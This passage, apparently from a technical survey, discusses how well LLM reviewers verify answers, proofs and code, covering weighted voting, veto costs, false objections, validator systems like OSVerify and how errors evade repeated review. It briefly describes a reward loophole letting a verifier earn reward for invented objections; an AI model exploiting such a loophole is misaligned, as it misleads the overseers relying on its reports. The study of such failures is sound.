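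The calculation is too optimistic. Kuang and colleagues assume that wrong samples are spread evenly over the wrong answers, but in the mowing example six of seven give the same wrong answer. They also assume that each verdict adds new evidence, but a reviewer that misses a mistake in one sample will probably miss it in the others.

Kuang and colleagues tested weights on maths problems, using five models to write solutions and seven process reward models to score the steps. The best weights differed greatly between pairs of models, but those for low scores were consistently negative. After calibration on problems with known answers, weighted voting beat a vote weighted by the raw scores while using 21% to 37% of the compute. Shu interprets the negative weights as a sign that voting against a reviewer can help, and suggests shared errors as the cause. A simpler reading is that these reviewers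 were working, since the negative weights belong to solutions with low scores, and a low score from a working reviewer should count against an answer.

Weighting votes can also take little compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model to score a solution in one pass, without writing out reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute used to generate them. On AIME 2025, picking the top-scoring of 32 solutions was less accurate than a plain vote (60.8% against 66.6%), but weighting the vote by the scores raised its accuracy to 68.8%.

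### The price of a veto

A vote is evidence, so a reviewer needs stronger evidence to overturn it. Agrawal and colleagues quantify this using GSM8K development data with four samples per question. An answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time, so their odds of being right differ by a factor of about 32. To justify overturning a three-to-one vote, a reviewer must therefore accept correct candidates at about 32 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For a two-one-one split the factor is 9.7, and for a tie any ratio above one is enough.

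The small models that wrote the answers fell far short as reviewers, with ratios of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. They lowered accuracy by two to three points on each benchmark, though the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. On the original version of the mowing question, the reviewer quoted the condition about the first four times word for word and then approved a solution that included payment for every mowing. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, reached ratios between 11.8 and 48.9. With the same instructions, it corrected 148 wrong majority answers and overturned only four right ones across 2,918 questions.

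Despite that record, the larger model rejected many correct candidates. It approved 86.7% of them on GSM8K but only 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. The rejections did little harm because the system returned the majority answer whenever no candidate passed, so it missed some chances to fix wrong answers but kept the correct ones it already had.

Without that fallback, a veto loses many more right answers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Theoria, the step-checking system described earlier, on open models and let it decline to answer. On 100 GPQA questions, attempted three times each, the author model's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. Answers certified by Theoria were right 87.6% of the time, but it certified answers on only 35% of attempts. Per 100 attempts, it gave up about 26 right answers to avoid 39 wrong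 ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

Much of the lost coverage came from execution errors rather than a reviewer's objections. These errors ended 112 of the 300 attempts on GPQA and 69 of the 90 on AIME 2025, where the system recorded only two refusals.

A veto is also less useful if the reviewer knows how the vote went. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a model shown a three-to-one split tends to side with the majority. They train their reviewer on cases where the majority was wrong, and have it compare solutions only at the steps where the solutions diverge. It beat a majority vote by up to five percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues took a simpler precaution and hid the vote counts.

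### Reviewing only when samples disagree

Reviews cost money, so common advice is to call the reviewer only when the samples disagree. Agrawal and colleagues did this and skipped the review on 74.1% of GSM8K questions. On the harder JEEBench, they skipped only 10.1%, and 46.2% of the unanimous answers they accepted without review were wrong.

This rule did not reduce accuracy in their system, because the reviewer could only choose among the sampled answers, and when all four agreed there was only one answer to choose. The rule does reduce accuracy in a system where a rejection can lead to a new attempt, a correction or a refusal to answer.

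*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of that kind. An agent attempted each office task, such as a financial report, ten times, and the same model then checked the results against the source files. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. One checking role settled disagreements between attempts, and another looked for errors in what all the attempts had in common. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's average score over five benchmarks.

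| Checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 49.6 |
| Disagreements only | 54.3 |
| Shared claims only | 52.6 |
| Both | 56.1 |

Checking disagreements was more worthwhile, but checking only those would have lost almost two points. Shared claims were harder to check because the reviewer had no conflicting value to help it locate an error. In about 70% of the shared errors that the reviewer missed, it had verified a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step. On one benchmark where the researchers matched the reviewer's verdicts to the grades, it never rejected a correct shared claim.

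Whether the reviewer should check close votes first depends on how bad the voters' shared errors are. Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated this in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* for nine voters who are normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. In a tenth of cases, they all rely on misleading evidence and are wrong far more often. A reviewer with a 2% error rate checks about a quarter of the cases, and its answer replaces the vote in those cases.

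| Voters' error rate on misleading evidence | No review | Close votes first | Random cases | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, checking close votes does worse than choosing cases at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first. At 90%, misleading evidence often produces unanimous wrong votes, and nearly a quarter of all unanimous votes are wrong. These results are calculated, not measured, but they show that a modest change in shared errors can reverse the advice about which votes to check first.

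Real panels can fail in this way. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples in which three models judged altered factual claims from memory, such as a film's release date moved by two days. All three accepted the false claim, so a rule based on disagreement would not have triggered a check. The same models rejected the claim when given a reference text.

Unanimous errors can also be rarer than they look. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the four-model panel had been marked unanimously wrong and found that two of the answers were right but in a format the grader did not recognise.

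Disagreement is useful only if the system measures it before the judges see each other's verdicts. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), Shu had seven models judge programs, then showed each model the others' verdicts and reasons. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. A rule that sends disagreements to a reviewer would then have sent only 4.8% of cases.

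A sensible compromise is to review most disagreements, plus a random sample of unanimous answers to estimate how often they are wrong.

### Reviews or more samples

Money spent on reviews could instead buy more samples, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same compute. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this comparison with one model in both roles. If an author writes S solutions, the reviewer checks each one V times, and a review is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

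S(1 + λV).

If each review takes twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2) and each solution gets 32 reviews, one reviewed solution uses as much compute as 65 unreviewed ones. A chart that compares the methods at equal numbers of solutions leaves out this difference. On such a chart, reviewing seemed to need only a quarter as many solutions as voting, but it needed eight times as much compute to match voting's best result.

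| Model | Questions | Compute to match the best vote | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8%, at 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4%, at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7%, at 64× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5%, at 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | accuracy almost doubled, at 256× |

Singhi and colleagues trained the two smallest models to review and only prompted the others. The MATH results come from 128 problems and the AIME results from 30, so several of the gains amount to a few questions at most. The compute comparison is more informative. An untrained reviewer needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained one to reach the same accuracy. Reviews helped most on hard problems, where they raised accuracy by up to 30% relative to the vote.

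Even with a large compute budget, the author should get more of any increase than the reviewer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of reviews per solution grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, the best allocation would be about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many reviews of each.

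Later work has not overturned this result. Montgomery and colleagues found that written reviews beat their low-compute weighted vote on AIME 2025 only once total compute exceeded that needed for about 35 samples. Gupta and colleagues compared Theoria with a vote over eight samples, which produced about as much text. When both answered 35% of the questions, Theoria was right 87.6% of the time and the vote 82.9%, but the uncertainty on the difference runs from −8 to +19 points. A vote over 30 samples, which used 1.57 times as many tokens as Theoria, answered more of the questions (41%) and was right more often on those it answered (92.7%).

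Agrawal and colleagues' result is the most favourable to reviewing, but they did not compare reviewing with extra sampling at equal compute. The reviews added between 44% and 100% to the number of tokens. At the top of that range, four more samples would have used about as many tokens as the reviews. They would probably have helped less, because the fourth sample had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, while the reviews added 3.5 to 5.9. It is harder to tell whether the stronger reviewer should have answered the questions itself, which Agrawal and colleagues did not test either. In Shu's code experiment, the tests alone beat every combination with the panel.

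More samples are a better use of the budget than a reviewer while the vote is still improving, which for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH lasted until about 128 solutions, or when the only available reviewer is a small model that makes the same mistakes as the author. Once accuracy has levelled off, more votes don't help, and a reviewer that does well on the contested questions is worth using even if it is expensive. If the samples rarely contain a right answer, a stronger author is a better use of the budget.

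## Finding errors and testing the objections

Reviewers that search hard for faults often reject correct candidates over errors that aren't there. One remedy is to add a validator, which checks whether each objection is real and serious before the system acts on it.

### Why reviewers invent errors

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one, and the models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks.

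| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs than with the shortest one and caught only four more buggy ones. More careful thought is an unlikely cause, because GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering and the longest prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. The request for a fix probably implies that the program has a bug. In the self-correction experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, a prompt that told models to find the problems with their answers was similarly harmful.

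Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations for false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error, such as < where the program needed ≤, and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

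A reviewer can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, it described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but identified the kind of bug only 59.1% of the time.

A reviewer can raise more false objections to a longer document. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in research papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its objections were correct. Repeated runs of the same model rarely found the same errors.

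### Rejecting on any objection

Pessimistic verification, a method from Huang and colleagues, accepts a proof only if none of several reviewers reports a flaw. In their tests, a majority vote among the reviewers barely improved on a single review, because the others outvote a lone reviewer who notices a subtle error.

If each reviewer accepts a share β of correct proofs and a share α of wrong ones, independently of the others, then n reviewers together accept

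βⁿ of the correct proofs and αⁿ of the wrong ones.

In a single review, GPT-5-mini accepts about 92% of correct olympiad proofs and 34% of wrong ones. If three independent reviewers with these rates all had to accept a proof, 77% of correct proofs and 4% of wrong ones would pass. Each further reviewer would remove most of the remaining wrong proofs, along with some of the correct ones.

In the most efficient version, the reviewer checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, with the rest of the proof still in view. It stops at the first reported flaw, so obvious errors take few checks to find. Three levels require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. For GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66% to 81.6% and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. The odds multiplier, β/α, rose from 2.7 to 4.6.

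Seven independent whole-proof reviews would have accepted only 55% of the correct proofs and almost none of the wrong ones. The actual checks agreed with each other much more than independent reviews would have, so most of the correct proofs were accepted, but many errors also passed every check.

The additional rejections are more harmful with some reviewers than with others. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections to proofs that human graders had marked correct.

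| Reviewer | Critical error the graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the apparent false rejections for the three stronger models were grading errors, but nearly all of those for Qwen3-30B-A3B were real. Under a rule that rejects on any objection, each of these mistaken objections would be enough to reject correct work.

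A later test was much less favourable. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 16 judgements of each complete solution and rejected the solution if any judgement was negative. On two of three mathematics benchmarks, this rule wrongly rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions with both reviewer models they tried. On the third, with GPT-5-mini as reviewer, it rejected no correct solutions and 82.9% of the wrong ones. The rule can therefore work very well, but users can't know whether it will without testing it on correct solutions.

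Setting the threshold between one and 16 objections is a compromise that Nie and colleagues call voting. Adding more votes soon stops helping. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as reviewer and false rejections limited to 5%, the share of wrong Putnam competition solutions rejected was 41.4% with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. Like repeated answers, repeated reviews don't correct a mistake the model usually makes. If it usually objects to a correct solution, most of the added votes will be objections too.

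### Separating the search from the check

A reviewer has to search a whole solution to find an error, but it can check a reported error just by deciding whether one specific claim holds. Nie and colleagues expected checking to be easier, partly because Tyen and colleagues had found that models often fail to locate a reasoning error but can correct it once told where it is.

When gpt-oss-120b judged whole research-level solutions, it rated a randomly chosen wrong one as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one with probability 0.68. When it judged individual reported errors, it separated serious ones from minor or invented ones with probability 0.90. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two numbers measure different things and a stronger model supplied the correct labels for the reported errors.

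An objection is easiest to check if it comes with evidence. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence a checker can examine to decide whether the claim is true. The critique is valid if the checker upholds it within a fixed budget. If the claim is that an answer is wrong, the witness could be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. A critique can also claim that nobody could verify the answer within the budget, in which case the witness identifies the missing step.

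Nie and colleagues give an example of a witness. Expert annotators had marked a solution correct even though it included a false claim about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The claim was that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. Cutting a square in half horizontally, and then cutting only the bottom half vertically, disproves this. The vertical cut ends at the middle of the horizontal one, where only two of the three pieces have a corner. Anyone can check this counterexample with a quick drawing.

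People can act as the validator. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes passages of code and explains what is wrong with them. Its longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by rewarding critiques for the number of passages they highlighted, but this did not show whether any particular comment was true. Paid programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Together, the programmers and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

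Software can check some objections too. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on tests, and if the original passed, they rejected the objection. Averaged over the five models, this cut the false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most models. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, which largely determine whether a program counts as correct. Someone with tests that good could run them without a reviewer. The method would be more useful where the tests can't establish on their own whether a program is correct, but it would also work less well with those weaker tests.

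### How OSVerify works

OSVerify, the system of Nie and colleagues, uses a language model for both roles and needs no tests or formal proofs. It has five steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each part again. It stops at a set depth, or earlier if a part is too simple to divide. At the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces, namely the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.
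2. For each piece, a proposer reads the problem and the whole solution and lists possible errors in that piece. It must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and trace the effect on the result. The list can be empty. The system merges identical entries.
3. A validator reads the problem, the whole solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. The system samples this verdict 16 times for every proposed error.
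4. Each proposed error gets a score, the share of verdicts that call it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, or zero if there are none.
5. The system rejects the solution if its score reaches a threshold t.

On the mowing question, the proposer might object that a solution answering 40 dollars counts the four unpaid mowings, and that it ignores possible tips. If the first objection is judged substantial in 15 of 16 verdicts and the second in one of 16, the solution scores 15/16, or 0.94. If the proposer raises only the objection about tips against a correct solution, that solution scores 1/16, or 0.06, and passes at any sensible threshold, whereas pessimistic verification would have rejected it.

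The proposer should lean towards reporting an essential step that lacks a justification, but the validator's prompt includes the warning "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL", meaning that rejecting a correct solution is worse than accepting a wrong one. Before confirming an objection, the validator must restate the exact claim under attack and check that any counterexample satisfies all of the claim's assumptions.

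Whether a gap is substantial depends on the purpose. Under the instructions for competition proofs, a missing non-routine argument is grounds for rejection. The instructions for research-level solutions allow expert sketches, so a gap is minor unless there is a specific reason to think the argument fails.

Taking the highest score makes sense because one fatal error is enough to sink a proof. It also means that every false objection is another chance to reject a correct solution. Suppose each correct solution draws three false objections and the validator wrongly confirms each with probability q, independently. It then rejects a share

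1 − (1 − q)³

of the correct solutions. To keep this below 5%, q must be below about 1.7%. A proposer can afford to be wrong often, but only if the validator is very reliable.

### Results with weak reviewers

Nie and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini as reviewers because newer models might have solved the problems themselves. They wanted to imitate research problems beyond the reviewer's ability. This assumes that strong models fail on research problems much as weaker models fail on easier ones.

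The three benchmarks are small:

- Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, and 58 wrong solutions written by language models.
- Hard2Verify has 37 correct and 163 wrong solutions to recent competition problems, all written by language models. Nie and colleagues moved five solutions from correct to wrong after re-examining them.
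- FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct and 59 wrong solutions to 20 research-level problems, some written by people and some by models.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Voting uses 16 judgements of the whole solution.

| Benchmark | Reviewer | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
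| Putnam100 | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| FirstProof-Eval | GPT-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

OSVerify did better in every comparison, though only slightly on Hard2Verify with GPT-5-mini. The exact figures are less reliable than this ranking. A 5% limit on false rejections allows the loss of two correct solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the other benchmarks, so a single unusual solution can move the threshold a lot. When Nie and colleagues redrew the verdicts from the same pool, the 70.4% figure had a standard deviation of 14 points. With no false rejections allowed, the untrained system with gpt-oss-120b could not reject anything on Putnam100, because at least one official solution received an objection with the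 highest possible score.

Putnam100 may also be easier than it looks, because its correct solutions are polished human texts and its wrong ones come from models, so a reviewer could tell them apart partly by style. Voting would benefit from the same cue, so style doesn't explain OSVerify's lead.

A more important weakness is that Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the evaluation set. They tried every threshold on the benchmark solutions and reported the best result that met the limit. A user with new candidates doesn't know which are correct, so they can't choose a threshold this way.

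They therefore ran a second test, using 100 other official Putnam solutions to set the threshold for gpt-oss-120b. Their statistical rule allows at most one of those 100 to score above the threshold, which gives 90% confidence that the actual rate of false rejections is below 5%. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions on Putnam100 (77.6%) and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 official solutions had drawn an objection in all 16 judgements. When the limit on false rejections was 10%, voting caught 17 wrong solutions and OSVerify caught 47. OSVerify therefore still catches more wrong solutions than voting on Putnam problems, although a threshold set on one kind of problem may not work for another.

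OSVerify also outperforms voting when both use about 128,000 tokens per solution. Under the same 5% limit on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions, OSVerify rejected 86.2%, and the version with a trained validator rejected 94.8%. These figures use the best settings within that token limit, again chosen on the evaluation set. On Hard2Verify, the proposer flagged about 3.4 possible errors per solution, and checking them took roughly half of all the tokens.

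A validator can also improve other ways of finding errors. In one test on Hard2Verify, several copies of gpt-oss-120b debated to find errors. Dividing the solutions into parts and validating each reported error raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 78.8% to 84.6%, with false rejections limited to 5%.

### How much human reading a reviewer saves

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for cases in which experts read every solution that passes. Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct, and the reviewer rejects a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones. For each correct solution that reaches the experts, they read on average

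1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

solutions. The 1 is the correct solution itself, and the fraction is the number of wrong ones that get through with it. This is another form of the earlier rule for odds, since the fraction is one divided by the odds that an accepted solution is correct.

If 10 of 100 candidate solutions are correct, an average of 9.5 correct ones pass at a false rejection rate of 5%. Voting with gpt-oss-120b rejects 38.4% of the 90 wrong solutions and lets about 55.4 through, so the experts read 64.9 solutions in total, or about 6.8 for each correct one. OSVerify lets only 26.6 wrong solutions through, which reduces the number read per correct solution to 3.8. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of correct candidates, using the Putnam100 rates throughout.

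| Correct candidates | No reviewer | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 65.2 | 31.8 | 11.8 |

When correct solutions are rare, the amount experts have to read is almost proportional to the share of wrong solutions the reviewer lets through, so halving that share nearly halves their work. A reviewer makes little difference when half of the candidates are correct.

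The formula leaves out the value of the correct solutions that the reviewer rejects. Raising the limit on false rejections from 5% to 10% would let OSVerify reject 77.9% of the wrong solutions. When 10% of solutions are correct, this would cut the reading from 3.8 to 3.2 solutions for each correct one found, but it would also double the number of correct solutions lost. For a rare discovery, that loss could easily outweigh the saved reading. The formula also counts every solution as equal work, although an expert may take much longer to refute a proof with a subtle error than an obviously bad one.

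### Errors in research papers

For research mathematics, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak reviewers with the strongest commercial models. They ran OSVerify on 11 preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. In every preprint, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected.

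This is a much better result than o3's in 2025, although the tasks differ. It doesn't measure precision, because a count of papers with at least one confirmed mistake leaves out any false objections the experts had to dismiss. The papers' main results fared well despite the mistakes, which also shows why a binary verdict suits this kind of review badly, since a mistake can be worth correcting without being a reason to reject the paper.

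OSVerify was also the checker in a system that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several parts of number theory and geometry. Experts confirmed the proofs, but Nie and colleagues did not report how the system would have done without the checker. In a paper on the Manin constant, OSVerify found a mistake that repeated reviews by other AI systems had missed.

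### Training a reviewer to report real errors

A system can check objections as they arise, and developers can also train the reviewer to make up fewer false ones. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, shows why rewarding the reviewer for correct verdicts isn't enough to achieve this.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier, which is the reviewer in this system, learned to summarise the problems it found and then predict the score. If the experts gave a proof score s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

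R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response contains both a summary and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole because it depends on the score and not on the problems in the summary. Suppose the experts give a mowing solution that answers 40 dollars a score of 0. A verifier that predicts 0 gets full reward whether it objects to counting the unpaid mowings or falsely claims that "10 × 4 is not 40". Inventing an error in a correct proof lowers the reward because it leads to a wrong score, but for a flawed proof, an invented objection can get the same reward as a real one.

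Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a validator for the verifier's reports. Mathematicians scored how well a sample of reports identified real problems and justified their scores, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. Its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

The false objection about 10 × 4 would now earn no reward if the meta-verifier rated it 0. After this training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so some of the gain could come from reports that get higher ratings without being more accurate. Ratings by mathematicians not involved in the training would have been stronger evidence.

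The meta-verifier also made it possible to label new proofs without experts:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that claims a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
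5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Searching many times makes it more likely that at least one report finds a subtle error, and requiring k confirmed reports means that one mistaken report isn't enough to mark a proof as flawed. This procedure completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no error rate. If the verifier never detected an error in a proof, the proof would get a score of 1 and the next verifier would learn to accept that error.

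The verifier's scores also served as the reward for training a model to write proofs, and the final model both wrote and reviewed them. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 reviews. Experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 reviews, and for the others it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. These results show that the whole system worked, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

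Nie and colleagues took a similar approach to train OSVerify's validator on 1,687 proposed errors. They labelled every objection to a correct solution as insufficient for rejection. Objections to a wrong solution can also be false, so they gave the untrained validator a reference answer and kept an objection as a real error only if the validator judged it substantial in at least three of five verdicts. The trained validator rejected 89.6% of the wrong solutions on Putnam100 at the 5% limit. When they skipped this check and treated all objections to wrong solutions as real, the figure was 84.8%.

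### Finding and checking bugs in code

Software security reviews have the same problem with false alarms. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, had three copies of DeepSeek-V3 look for security holes in short C and C++ functions. One followed the structure of the code, one compared it with known types of vulnerability, and one looked at error handling and unusual inputs. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read the code and all three reports and gave the final verdict.

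The test used 132 vulnerable functions and 130 repaired ones from Juliet, a collection of artificial test cases. Precision is the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable.

| System | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 132 of 132 | 106 of 130 | 55.5% |
| Three experts | 132 of 132 | 119 of 130 | 52.6% |
| Three experts and validator | 132 of 132 | 78 of 130 | 62.9% |

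Without a validator, three experts were less precise than one because they raised more false alarms and the single expert had already found every vulnerability. The validator removed 41 false alarms without dismissing any real vulnerabilities.

The system still flagged 60% of the safe functions, which would make it hard to use day to day. A rule that flagged everything would have had a precision of 50.4%. The validator did well when the repair added a visible check. It wrongly flagged only one of nine functions with a repaired null-pointer bug, but all ten whose repair prevented the program from exhausting memory or another resource. Wang did not test Qwen3-8B on the code alone or a second DeepSeek-V3 as validator, so the improvement could come from the separate checking step, the different model, or both.

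Anthropic sells a code review service with the same division of work. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents read a proposed change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Customers can require more evidence, such as a file and line citation for every claim about the code's behaviour.

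Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from the company's own use. The share of proposed changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25, depending partly on how many findings need checking.

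The rate of less than 1% is far below the error rates in the experiments, but it isn't directly comparable. It omits false or trivial findings that engineers ignored without marking. Anthropic's figures also don't include the share of bugs the service missed, so a very cautious validator that discarded many real findings could produce the same low rate. False alarms do less harm here than in a system with a veto, because the findings never block a change and an engineer decides what to do about each one.

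## Errors that survive repeated review

A system can review each candidate several times and accept only those that pass every review. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline requires five passes, and DeepSeekMath-V2 stopped revising a proof early only if the proof passed 64 reviews. Each extra review helps less if the errors that survived earlier reviews are harder to catch than the rest.

If they are no harder to catch, every wrong candidate has the same chance α of passing each review and every correct one has the same chance β. Each review then multiplies the odds by the same factor as a single review would:

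odds after k acceptances = p/(1 − p) × (β/α)ᵏ.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and each review accepts all of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, independently of earlier reviews. Of the candidates that pass one review, 76.9% are correct. After five reviews the figure is 99.8%, and after ten only about six accepted candidates in a million are wrong. If this held for every review, the failure rate would shrink exponentially, and a few reviews would make almost any accepted output trustworthy.

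### Why later reviews catch less

Han drops the assumption that all errors are equally easy to catch. Each error has its own chance of passing a review, perhaps 5% for an arithmetic slip and 90% for a natural misreading of the question. Errors that are more likely to pass therefore make up a larger share of the errors that reach the second review than of those in the first.

Suppose two kinds of error are equally common, and one has a 10% chance of passing each review while the other has a 50% chance. On average, 30% of errors pass the first review. Five in six of those are the more convincing kind, so 43% of them also pass the second review. This means 1% of the first kind and 25% of the second pass both reviews, an average of 13%, compared with 9% if every error had a 30% chance each time.

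In general, the share of wrong candidates that pass k reviews is the average of αᵏ over all errors. This is the k-th moment of α, written E[αᵏ]. If the reviewer accepts every correct candidate, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) E[αᵏ]).

The average of αᵏ is always at least the k-th power of the average α, so assuming every error has the same α can overstate how well repeated reviews work but never understate it.

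In Han's main example, half of the candidates are again correct and the average false acceptance rate is 30%. Two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3, and each error's chance of being accepted is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The last column below is calculated from this distribution.

| Reviews | Share correct if all errors are equally easy to catch | Share correct with correlation 0.3 | Chance that the last review accepts an error that passed the others |
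|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five reviews, 4.7% of the accepted candidates are wrong, about 20 times as many as the simpler calculation predicts. After ten, the simpler calculation is off by a factor of about 3,000. The first row is the same in both columns, so testing a reviewer once on each candidate does not reveal the problem.

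More reviews still help in this example, but slowly. Reaching 99% takes 15 reviews instead of four, and reaching 99.9% takes about 65 instead of six. In a long series, doubling the number of reviews divides the failure rate by only about three.

### The blind-spot ceiling

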